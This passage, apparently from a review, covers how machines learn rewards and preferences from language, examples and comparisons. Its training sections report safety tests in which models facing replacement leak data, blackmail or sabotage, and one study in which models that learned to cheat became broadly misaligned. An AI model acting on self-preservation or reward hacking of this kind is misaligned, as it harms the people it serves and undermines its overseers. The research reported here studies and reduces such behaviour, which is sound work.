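The two pragmatic rules helped. Across live and replayed messages, the pragmatic learner scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal one (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). The difference between the literal learner and the neural network wasn't significant.

The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of human learners, but the comparison is imperfect. Unlike the programs, human learners saw their score after each level, which gave them extra evidence about the rewards. However, they had to steer the robot with the arrow keys, while the programs chose among the 124 sets of objects that a player could collect. The two groups of teachers also came from different recruitment sites.

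The literal and pragmatic learners did worst with instructions, as the mushroom study would lead us to expect.

The neural network had trouble with descriptions of bad features, such as "Yellow is bad", because its training data contained so few of them. It also did much better with messages from many teachers (47.6) than with replayed messages from one teacher at a time (25.3), so it may have been sensitive to individual writing styles.

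### Reading free text without word lists

The literal and pragmatic learners relied on a list of colour words ("pink", "magenta", "purple", "violet") and on search patterns for the names of corners. Someone would have to rebuild the list and the patterns for every new task. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) instead used BERT, a neural network that had already learned about language from a large body of text.

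Lin and colleagues used a flight-booking task. A user saw three flights and told an assistant which one to book. The user's preferences, hidden from the assistant, were eight weights on features such as carrier and price. The assistant then saw new flights and could either guess which one the user would prefer or ask for another message. From 813 games, the researchers collected 2,568 messages such as "one stop that is short" and "anything but american".

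A message like "the JetBlue flight" picks out a flight and also suggests what the user cares about. Lin and colleagues modelled the probability of a message u, given weights θ, as a mixture:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The first part covers users who only want to identify the best flight on the screen, and the second covers users who describe their preferences. The number α plays much the same role as the horizon in the mushroom model, but Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 instead of inferring it.

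Suppose the best flight is the only JetBlue flight and the only direct one, and the user says "the JetBlue flight". At first, the user is equally likely to care about JetBlue or about direct flights. Someone who only wants to identify the flight could use either description, so P_action is 0.5 in both cases. Someone describing their preferences might say "JetBlue" with probability 0.8 if they care about the airline and 0.1 if they care about direct flights. Averaging these probabilities with P_action gives 0.65 and 0.30, so there is a 68% chance that the user cares about JetBlue. The action part alone would leave that chance at 50%, and the reward part alone would raise it to 89%.

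Lin and colleagues tested the inferred weights on 1,000 random sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The mixture picked the user's best flight 59.1% of the time, the action part alone 52.8%, and the reward part alone 57.8%. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would give 60.2%. The test used the 91 games in which players had communicated best, so typical users might be harder to understand.

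Words mattered most at the start of a game, because users tended to mention the features they cared about most. Later they repeated themselves, while each new flight they asked for provided fresh evidence about all the features.

The mixture is a compromise for ambiguous messages. A user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may just be pointing out a flight. Lin and colleagues also tested picking the better of the two parts for each round, which requires knowledge a real assistant wouldn't have, and accuracy rose to 62.9%.

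An assistant could ask users what they want, but *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) reports that language models rarely ask questions unprompted. When the models were unsure, they often added goals the user didn't have. Asking questions first helped under some conditions but not reliably.

### Language models that write the reward function

Lin and colleagues still had to choose the eight features themselves. Newer language models can write the whole reward function as a computer program. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes Eureka, an influential system in which GPT-4 wrote reward code and improved it over many training runs. Eureka matched human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

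Language can also modify or replace parts of a reward function. In *VORTEX* (2025), a language model uses verbal feedback to adjust an existing reward. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two robot performances on qualities they name themselves, and a reward model learns to score new performances on each quality.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that machines trained on rewards generated by systems like Eureka often complete a task but not in the way the user asked. One reason is that the program may have no variable for what the user is talking about.

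In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in three simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them and staying away from a stool whenever it was fetching or delivering an egg. GPT-4o wrote two kinds of reward function. A "flat" reward depends only on the current situation and action, while a "hierarchical" reward can also depend on the agent's current subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and the previous one.

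A flat reward can't express "alternate", because nothing in the current situation records what the agent delivered last. GPT-4o often made up a variable for the last item, which caused an error, or inferred the item from the agent's position. It also wrote flat rewards that penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an egg, so the agent didn't avoid the stool on the way.

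The hierarchical rewards did much better than the flat ones. In a rescue task, the agent had to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on the next. Of the 13 agents trained on hierarchical rewards that completed the task, 10 (77%) followed this rule perfectly, compared with 12.5% of those trained on flat rewards. Human raters gave the two groups 4.76 and 2.42 on a five-point scale for following the rule.

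The third task was to chop vegetables in a particular order. A flat reward can express this, but only 1 of 10 agents with flat rewards managed it, compared with 13 of 14 with hierarchical rewards. For the flat version, GPT-4o had to write code that identified from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. A stronger model might write that code correctly, but no model can write a correct rule about the past for a reward function that has no access to it.

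### Checking what the machine learned to do

Another way to catch mistakes is to watch the trained machine. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a four-legged robot told to trot. It may learn to pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, which earns a high reward for moving forward but isn't a trot.

Sadikoglu and colleagues' system trains a simulated robot on a generated reward and films it. A model that can interpret video compares the film with the request, and language models use its comments to revise the reward code. The system keeps a record of every attempt, so it can return to an earlier version if a change makes things worse. On three difficult gaits, average accuracy was 51% with the full system, 11% without the record, and 2% without the record or the video comments. The researchers didn't test the record without the video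 comments, so the separate contribution of the comments is unclear.

ROOT's final robots did well but were not always the best. ROOT scored 86.8% on trotting, compared with 79.6% for Eureka, but one other method beat it on a spider-like creep and another beat it on a sideways crawl. The researchers measured how much each final robot varied from run to run but didn't repeat the whole search, so luck may account for some of these differences.

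Video models can also be poor judges. A panel of them rated one robot's trot 4.61 out of 5, nearly the same as the 4.67 it gave ROOT's robot, but the first robot scored only 9.8% on the researchers' own measure. That measure multiplies scores for staying upright, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so it's unclear from the low score which of these went wrong.

### Changing which features count

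A correction may also reveal that the machine is using the wrong features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system that uses GPT-4o to edit the list of features. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance from a wooden bowl.

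In a simulated task that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is optimal. Asking GPT-4o for a new list of features in a single step scored 0.78, and a system that could only add features scored 0.69. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX higher than the add-only system for understanding what they meant.

Removing features is a more careful version of the 2021 rule about unmentioned features, because the language model judges the relevance of each feature instead of lowering all the unmentioned ones. But these judgments depend on common sense about what most people want. If a user cares only about the laptop, the robot would still avoid the phone as well. FLEX also learns the weights only from demonstrations, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change them. *QuickLAP* (2025) adjusts the weights using both language and physical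 corrections.

Users can catch some of these errors if the machine tells them what it has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model had identified ten dimensions for each subject, such as "privacy" for the dilemmas and "emotional depth" for the films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some people saw three inferences about their preferences, which they could approve, remove or move to a different level, such as from "like" to "indifferent".

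The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predictions about choices that the model hadn't seen.

| Step | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people approve or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Letting people change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from starting with sensible dimensions. Editing usually helped too, especially when the model had seen only a few choices. But people who approved or removed inferences about their taste in films clearly preferred the edited profile, even though it predicted their choices no better than the unedited one. A person's approval of a reward function is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

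## Do language models learn more from stated rules or from examples?

Language models can learn a task from a stated rule or from examples. Either can go in the *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers, or be used in *training*, which changes the model itself. In prompts, a stated rule often works at least as well as ten examples. In training, models can learn to recite a rule without following it. The best training results so far have mostly come from combining explanations with examples of good behaviour.

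In this research, an "instruction" is usually a rule for a whole task, such as "Map country names to their capitals". It covers cases nobody has mentioned, so it is more like the descriptions in the mushroom game than like "Take the spotted red one."

### One rule or ten examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave 12 small models about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into Spanish. The prompt contained either ten worked examples or one instruction. A larger model wrote many instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each small model.

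The table shows average accuracy. A "base" model has only learned to predict text, while a "tuned" one has also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations.

| Model | Base, examples | Base, instruction | Tuned, examples | Tuned, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 58% | 80% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66% | 55% | 69% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 71% | 79% | 83% |
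| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 77% | 85% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 82% | 77% | 84% |

The base Llama models did better with examples than with instructions. Tuning raised their accuracy with instructions by 8 to 19 points but their accuracy with examples by only 2 to 6, so the gap mostly disappeared or reversed. OLMo 2 did better with instructions even before tuning.

The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because the researchers selected the best instructions but not the best examples. They also left out six tasks whose instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer, which examples show automatically.

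The models had also already learned most of what these tasks required. A model that has learned the capital of Egypt only has to recognize that someone is asking for it. Learners in the robot game didn't yet know which objects were valuable and had to find out, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Examples can be ambiguous for models, as they are for people. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), models were more accurate when the examples pointed clearly to one rule than when they fitted several, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gave a different answer from applying the rule, and about a third of the models tended to copy.

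Adding examples to an instruction doesn't always help. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples raised the share of acceptable answers for only 12 of 20 models, and the gains were small.

### Do rules and examples work the same way inside a model?

Two prompts can lead to the same answer through different internal processes. Davidson and colleagues looked for these processes in *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Their method has four steps:

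1. Record each head's average output while the model succeeds at a task, once with examples and once with instructions.
2. Give the model an uninformative prompt, such as examples with shuffled answers or an irrelevant sentence instead of the instruction. Set one head to its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Choose the 20 heads that help most across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is called a *function vector*.
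4. Add this vector to the model's internal activity and test whether the model now does the task without being told what it is.

The vectors did carry information about the tasks. Those from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The models relied on mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions, but the processes are partly shared. The top 20 heads for each had seven in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, because these models have 672 and 1,024 heads, respectively.

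Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which could help explain why prompts that combine a rule with examples often do well. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information. Davidson and colleagues also point out that a common representation could exist in a form their method doesn't detect.

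### Counting a rule in examples

Researchers have measured how many examples a sentence is worth to models as well as to people. In an early study, *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), Le Scao and Rush trained models on increasing numbers of labelled examples, either with the task worded as a prompt or with a new output layer and no such wording. Models trained without a prompt typically needed hundreds more examples to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the range of accuracies that both methods reached.

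That figure is for training, and it includes any benefit from presenting the task in a form the model already knew. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, asked the same question about rules in prompts, using more recent models. In one task, the model had to sort messages into folders A and B. The messages varied in six properties, such as whether they requested a payment or concerned travel. A message belonged in A if it met two requirements, such as requesting a payment and not concerning travel. There were 60 possible rules.

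Some prompts included a note about the rule. A broad note named one of the two relevant properties, which left 20 possible rules. A specific note gave one requirement in full and named the other property, which left two possible rules. An unreliable note was a specific note with a stated 50% chance of being wrong.

The table shows how many extra sorted messages each note was worth. The "ideal" learner weighs all the evidence correctly. Both models reasoned before answering.

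| Note | Sorted messages already in the prompt | Ideal | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less |
| Broad | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Unreliable | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Unreliable | 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The specific note became more valuable once the model had seen some examples. Without a note, a message in folder B rules out only 15 of the 60 rules. But if the note has narrowed the choice to "payment and travel" or "payment but no travel", any message that requests a payment is enough to identify the correct rule. Telling and showing each make the other more informative, which is a good reason to combine them.

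A high exchange rate can also mean that the learner is bad at learning from examples. After GPT-6 Sol had seen two messages, the specific note was worth another 13.5 messages to it without reasoning, more than the note was worth to the ideal learner. But the model's predictions were much worse than the ideal learner's, with an average squared error of 0.130 against 0.027. The note looked valuable because the model learned slowly without it. The same caution applies to the human experiments with generics.

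Reasoning mattered in a second task too. The model had to predict the next number in a series, and the prompt described the numbers' average as precisely as 36 examples would have. No model got a third of the benefit an ideal learner would get from this description without reasoning, but four of the six predicted almost as well as the ideal learner when they could reason.

### A precise rule that may be wrong

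Doubt about a rule can remove most of its value. Suppose a learner has to estimate five weights, like those of a reward function, and starts with a variance of 10 for each. A reliable description that gives every weight to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description is of a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples.

A learner with no examples can't tell whether the description applies. The best it can do is hedge, by moving each estimate 90% of the way to the stated value. If p is the probability that the description applies, the expected squared error is:

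5 × [(1 − p²) × 10 + p² × 0.01]

This is 0.05 when p = 1 and about 9.5 when p = 0.9, compared with 50 without a description. Making the doubtful description more precise hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the first term. Examples help because they show whether the description fits. After 100 examples, the same description is worth another 83.5 examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples to any instruction that may be wrong.

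Models can use examples to check a description, but only under some conditions. In one version of the number task, the prompt gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong. When the prompt also specified what would be true if the description was wrong, three models with reasoning adjusted how much they relied on the description almost exactly as much as the examples warranted (slopes of 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 is ideal). When the prompt specified only that the average would be unknown if the description was wrong, they adjusted far too little (slopes of 0.01 to 0.30).

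Ordinary prompts are usually even less explicit. When the description gave the average as "about" one number, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often just repeated the first number. In a case where four examples should have outweighed the description four to one, the model gave the description 72% of the weight. This resembles the way people kept following false advice about which symbol would pay off, though it isn't strictly an error, because the wording leaves unclear exactly how much to trust the number.

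### Preferences that are hard to put into words

People may recognise an email in their own style without being able to describe that style. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues compared examples with written guidance. Participants chose email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote example emails. They also wrote prompts and refined them after seeing the results. Later, they compared emails produced by different methods.

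| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO (the researchers' way of training on demonstrations) | 68.8% |
| Ordinary training on demonstrations | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Participants' own written prompts | 46.9% |
| No guidance | 27.3% |

DITTO did significantly better than every other method. However, it differs from written prompts in two ways, because it changes the model and also uses examples instead of written guidance. When both methods used only a prompt, demonstrations beat written guidance by less than five points. The study therefore strongly supports DITTO but only weakly supports the general claim that people convey their taste better by example. Newer models may also follow written guidance better than those available in 2024.

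Stated rules and examples both depend on the user to think of what matters. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), the model asks the user open-ended questions instead. The paper compares this with user-written prompts and labelled examples, and concludes that questions can overcome many of the problems with both. Later results are less encouraging, including a 2026 finding that models seldom ask questions unprompted.

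### Training on a rule

Language models learn a rule less reliably from training data than from the prompt. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on short programs that transform one whole number into another. The models then had to work out a program's output from its name and an input, without seeing the code.

Training language models on a program's code alone taught them almost nothing about how to run it. They first needed practice on other programs, with both the code and worked examples. After this practice, Qwen3-14B got 37% of answers right on new programs when trained only on their code.

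After this practice, a model learned as much from the code of one program as from up to 100 worked examples. But the practice involved 100 programs with 30 examples each, so needing fewer examples afterward helps only someone with many rules to teach. The models also learned better from code than from the same rules in English.

Rules can correct a bias in the examples. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet, using examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. The model did worse on the rarer shifts. Training on program code for the ciphers instead made performance more even, and combining the code with the biased examples worked best.

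### Explaining good behaviour

To teach models to behave well, AI companies can likewise train them on examples of good conduct, on documents that explain the principles behind it, or on both. The explanations can determine which of several possible lessons a model takes from the same examples.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to express the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

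Li and colleagues then tested models in a more serious scenario. A model manages a company's email, finds out that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The training examples were simple conversations, so the tests measured how well the training generalised to a very different situation. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

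| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Documents alone did much worse than documents and examples combined. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so part of their benefit was that the model needed fewer examples.

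The documents worked better when they gave reasons or more detail. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that split them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

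In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also found that adding reasons to the examples helped. They began with a model that misbehaved in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

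This experiment compares showing with showing plus an explanation, so it doesn't measure what explanation alone would achieve. The better examples may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers generated them with extra instructions about good conduct.

The most efficient training data showed the assistant giving thoughtful advice to users who faced a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and the model trained on it also behaved better in a broader set of tests.

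### Knowing a principle and acting on it

Three other studies show that documents about good behaviour aren't enough. In one, a team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described desirable traits, on conversations that demonstrated them, or on both. The conversations improved behaviour in all four kinds of safety test, while the documents improved it in most. Documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits, but early versions of the model that could name them didn't reliably show them in conversation.

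OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more negative result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well in fictional scenarios, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. The models differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In realistic conversations and tasks, the difference mostly disappeared, and the model trained on documents about bad behaviour sometimes did better.

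These models had no safety training after the documents, which may be why the effect was so weak. That would be consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that documents work best when examples follow. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with fictional stories followed mainly by general training, so the lack of examples may not fully explain the weak effect. The studies also used different documents, models and tests.

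Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented cheating on training tasks as acceptable. They hoped to change an existing association, so that models which later learned to cheat would not start to misbehave more widely. The models spoke favourably of cheating, as intended, but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. In these experiments, documents were better at adding new associations than at replacing old ones.

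The most important difference between language models and human learners is probably the gap between knowing a rule and acting on it. Stone-tool students who heard a method explained could at least try to follow it, even if they lacked the skill to use it well. A model trained on a rule may not use it at all until it has practised turning other rules into behaviour. Putting the rule in the prompt mostly avoids this problem. It also keeps the rule available while the model works, which removes the memory burden that gave demonstrations an advantage when people had to recall a sequence of actions.

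Another difference is that models often train on thousands of similar examples and can pick up patterns that no teacher intended. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was vague. Each training example was sensible, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" A person would probably have realised that vagueness was the reason for asking, but the examples gave the model little evidence of this because they rarely showed when *not* to ask. Mixing the examples with ordinary conversations helped with this kind of problem.

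## Which kind of feedback should a reward learner ask for?

A machine that is learning what someone values can ask them to demonstrate the task, pick the better of two attempts, correct a movement or describe what matters. Each of these ways of informing the machine is a *feedback channel*. In simulations, demonstrations narrow down the reward function fastest at first, while comparisons are better for settling the details. Descriptions are especially useful for finding out which features matter.

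### Treating all feedback as a choice

A sentence and a push on a robot's arm are hard to compare without a common scale. Jeon and colleagues provide one by treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the person sees the options, as when a robot shows two paths and asks which is better. Often the options are implicit, as when someone demonstrates one path but could have taken any other.

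Each option must also correspond to something the robot could do, because the reward function gives values to behaviour, not to words or buttons. The exponential rule used earlier for demonstrations, with an added parameter β, then gives the probability that a person chooses option c:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that c implies)

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two paths is worth 1 point more than the other, the person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

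The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Criticism implies that the robot did worse than the person expected. A sentence such as "Avoid the rug" corresponds to all the paths that stay off the rug, and its value is the average reward of those paths.

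A small example shows how many reward functions each kind of feedback rules out. A robot arm carries a mug and can pass close to or far from a laptop, a person and a table, which makes eight possible paths. Passing close to each one adds −1, 0 or 1 to the reward, so there are 27 possible reward functions. The user wants the robot to avoid the laptop and doesn't care about the rest. The results table assumes that the user never picks a worse option when a better one is available.

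| Feedback | Options | Reward functions left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: prefers a path far from the laptop to one that is close to it but otherwise the same | 2 paths | 18 |
| Sentence: "Stay away from the laptop" | 6 sentences ("stay close to" or "stay away from" each thing) | 10 |
| Demonstration: far from the laptop, close to the person and the table | 8 paths | 8 |
| The sentence and the demonstration | – | 5 |

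The demonstration replaces three comparisons, one for each feature. It also leaves fewer reward functions than the sentence, eight rather than ten, but they are less useful. The laptop doesn't matter in four of the eight, compared with one of the ten. The user's path happened to pass close to the person and the table, and the robot can't tell that this was an accident.

A learner that also assumes unmentioned features don't matter would get the right answer from the sentence alone, but only because this user has no other preferences.

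The formula suits instructions better than descriptions. "Stay away from the laptop" specifies a set of paths, while "spots are worth 1" describes the reward function. The flight-booking model of Lin and colleagues therefore had a separate part for users who describe their preferences.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

If several pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known, the learner can multiply their probabilities, even if they came from different channels. It can also work out in advance which channel should reduce its uncertainty most. Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers in eight grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the amounts of red, green and blue. The learner made ten requests in four of the grids, and the researchers tested it in the other four.

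Demonstrations ruled out many possible reward functions at first but soon added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but kept helping. A learner that could request either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer requests than one limited to comparisons. It asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later.

The rule for choosing which feedback to ask for slightly favoured demonstrations, because it judged them by how much they would rule out on average, but comparisons by the less helpful of the two answers. This bias could have made the learner switch to comparisons too late, but it can't explain why the learner that received only demonstrations stopped improving.

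Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found a similar pattern. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. Demonstrations show only which path is best from a given starting point, whereas comparisons can also rank bad paths and paths that start in different places. Those rankings matter if the best path isn't available later.

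Larian and colleagues also present a proof that unlimited comparisons beat unlimited demonstrations, but it doesn't account for ties. In the mug example, four paths are equally good for a user who cares only about the laptop. If the user demonstrates all four, the robot can conclude that the person and the table don't matter, which leaves two reward functions. If the robot learns only from pairs in which one path is strictly better, six remain. Allowing the answer "no difference" also reduces this to two. A robot that asks for comparisons should therefore offer that answer, especially if people are likely to be indifferent to some features.

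### Where to ask matters too

More feedback from the same environment can stop helping. If the laptop and the person are always side by side, no path can show which of them the user wants the robot to avoid. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result agrees with the earlier finding by Cao and colleagues that observers sometimes need to see behaviour in different environments.

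One method chooses the environments first. It lists every constraint on the reward function that feedback in each environment could reveal, then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until it has covered them all. It then chooses feedback within those environments in the same way.

The experiment used 50 simple grids and 50 containing lava, with ten of each kept for the final test. It compared the selected feedback with feedback drawn at random from the training grids. With the selected feedback, the learner earned the maximum on the new simple grids and nearly the maximum on the new lava grids, whichever channel it used. Random feedback did worse throughout. Weaker channels needed more environments. On the lava grids, the program used an average of 5.5 for demonstrations and 12 for emergency stops.

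Emergency stops did better than comparisons on the lava grids with random feedback. The simulated teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava. Two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparing them usually taught the robot little about it, though comparisons can be informative when the paths are better chosen.

These results come from a perfect teacher who knew the true reward function and how every training grid worked. A robot still learning the reward function can't choose its questions this way, so the results show how much good questions could help but don't show how to find them.

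### Naming the feature in doubt

A robot can find better questions by looking for gaps in the demonstrations it already has. Suppose someone guides a robot arm past a person at distances of 39, 40 and 41 cm, but past a laptop at 10, 35 and 60 cm. The demonstrator was probably controlling the distance to the person. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy to attend to it.

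Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a system that asks about such features:

1. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task.
2. The system measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to that feature.
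3. The robot names the feature that the person probably neglected, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
4. When it learns the reward function, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

Twelve people each taught a real robot arm carrying a mug under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the feature. The change in score is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test paths.

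| What the robot did | Change in score | Workload rating | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward function. The differences in workload and preference weren't significant.

Most of the improvement depended on the special weighting of demonstrations in step 4. When the researchers gave all demonstrations equal weight, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature justifies that weighting because the robot can then assume that the person attended to the feature. The study doesn't establish that the new demonstrations themselves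 were much better, but twelve people are too few to rule it out.

When the robot named a feature in its request, people mostly reported concentrating on that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the features it hadn't named. When they watched the robot's behaviour instead, they often misjudged which feature was the problem.

The researchers made the robot's task easier by having it always name the correct feature and by telling participants in advance that all four features mattered. So the study couldn't test whether the system can distinguish a feature people neglected from one they don't care about. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

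Asking for more demonstrations also makes people repeat the part they have already struggled with. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it has learned about features the person controlled well, starts over on the neglected ones and treats irrelevant ones as worth about 0. It then shows two paths that differ in the neglected feature and asks the person to focus on that feature when comparing them.

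In simulation, starting from these corrected beliefs gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function, and each helped more when combined with the other.

The robot interprets the answer as if the person had considered only the named feature. The simulated users did that, but a real user might choose a path because it kept the mug upright. The robot would then draw the wrong conclusion about the distance to the laptop.

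### Using words to interpret a demonstration

The teacher can also narrate the demonstration. In an early example, *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018), people wore a camera and a microphone and described what they were doing as they moved household objects. A sentence such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle" identified the goal and marked where one demonstration ended and the next began.

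A neural network learned to recognise whether a picture matched a phrase such as "the orange is in the bowl". It used the last frames of each demonstration as examples of the goal and the first frames as counterexamples. After 14 videos, its accuracy on four spatial relations rose from 51% to 92%. With counterexamples chosen at random from ordinary photographs, accuracy was 50%. The contrast between the same objects before and after the action seems to have been important.

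Tung and colleagues then used the network's judgments as a reward for a simulated robot that put objects into containers. It succeeded 88% of the time with familiar objects, compared with 96% for a robot trained on perfect rewards. With new objects, the success rates were 50% and 78%. The researchers argue that narrated demonstrations need less data than silent ones, but they didn't train a system on silent demonstrations for comparison.

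Newer systems use language models to identify which features an instruction refers to. In the system by Hwang and colleagues, a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system slightly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model if its output changes. This works better than deleting those numbers, because the language model sometimes marks a relevant one as irrelevant.

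The system needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method. Both methods received the same demonstrations and instructions, so the result is evidence that the system uses language with demonstrations better, but not that instructions convey more than demonstrations.

Demonstrations can also clarify ambiguous instructions. When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and generated possible meanings. These included the right one 76.4% of the time in tests where the user cared about only one feature. Hwang and colleagues also tested the main method on a real robot, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. It again did better than the earlier method, though experts probably give more consistent demonstrations than ordinary users.

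Combining telling and showing can also keep a robot from accumulating irrelevant features. In a further test of FLEX, the feature-editing system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, users typed corrections and experts gave demonstrations on a real robot arm. FLEX learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence and kept performing well, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features built up.

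### What the choice should depend on

None of these robot studies let the learner choose among demonstrations, comparisons and free language from real people. Advice on which kind to ask for therefore has to combine these studies with the experiments on human learners. The table lists five conditions and the support for each.

| Condition | What it favours | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The goal depends on a combination of features | Descriptions | Human experiments; simulations with neural networks |
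| Person and machine don't share the relevant features | Demonstrations | Human experiments, with people as learners |
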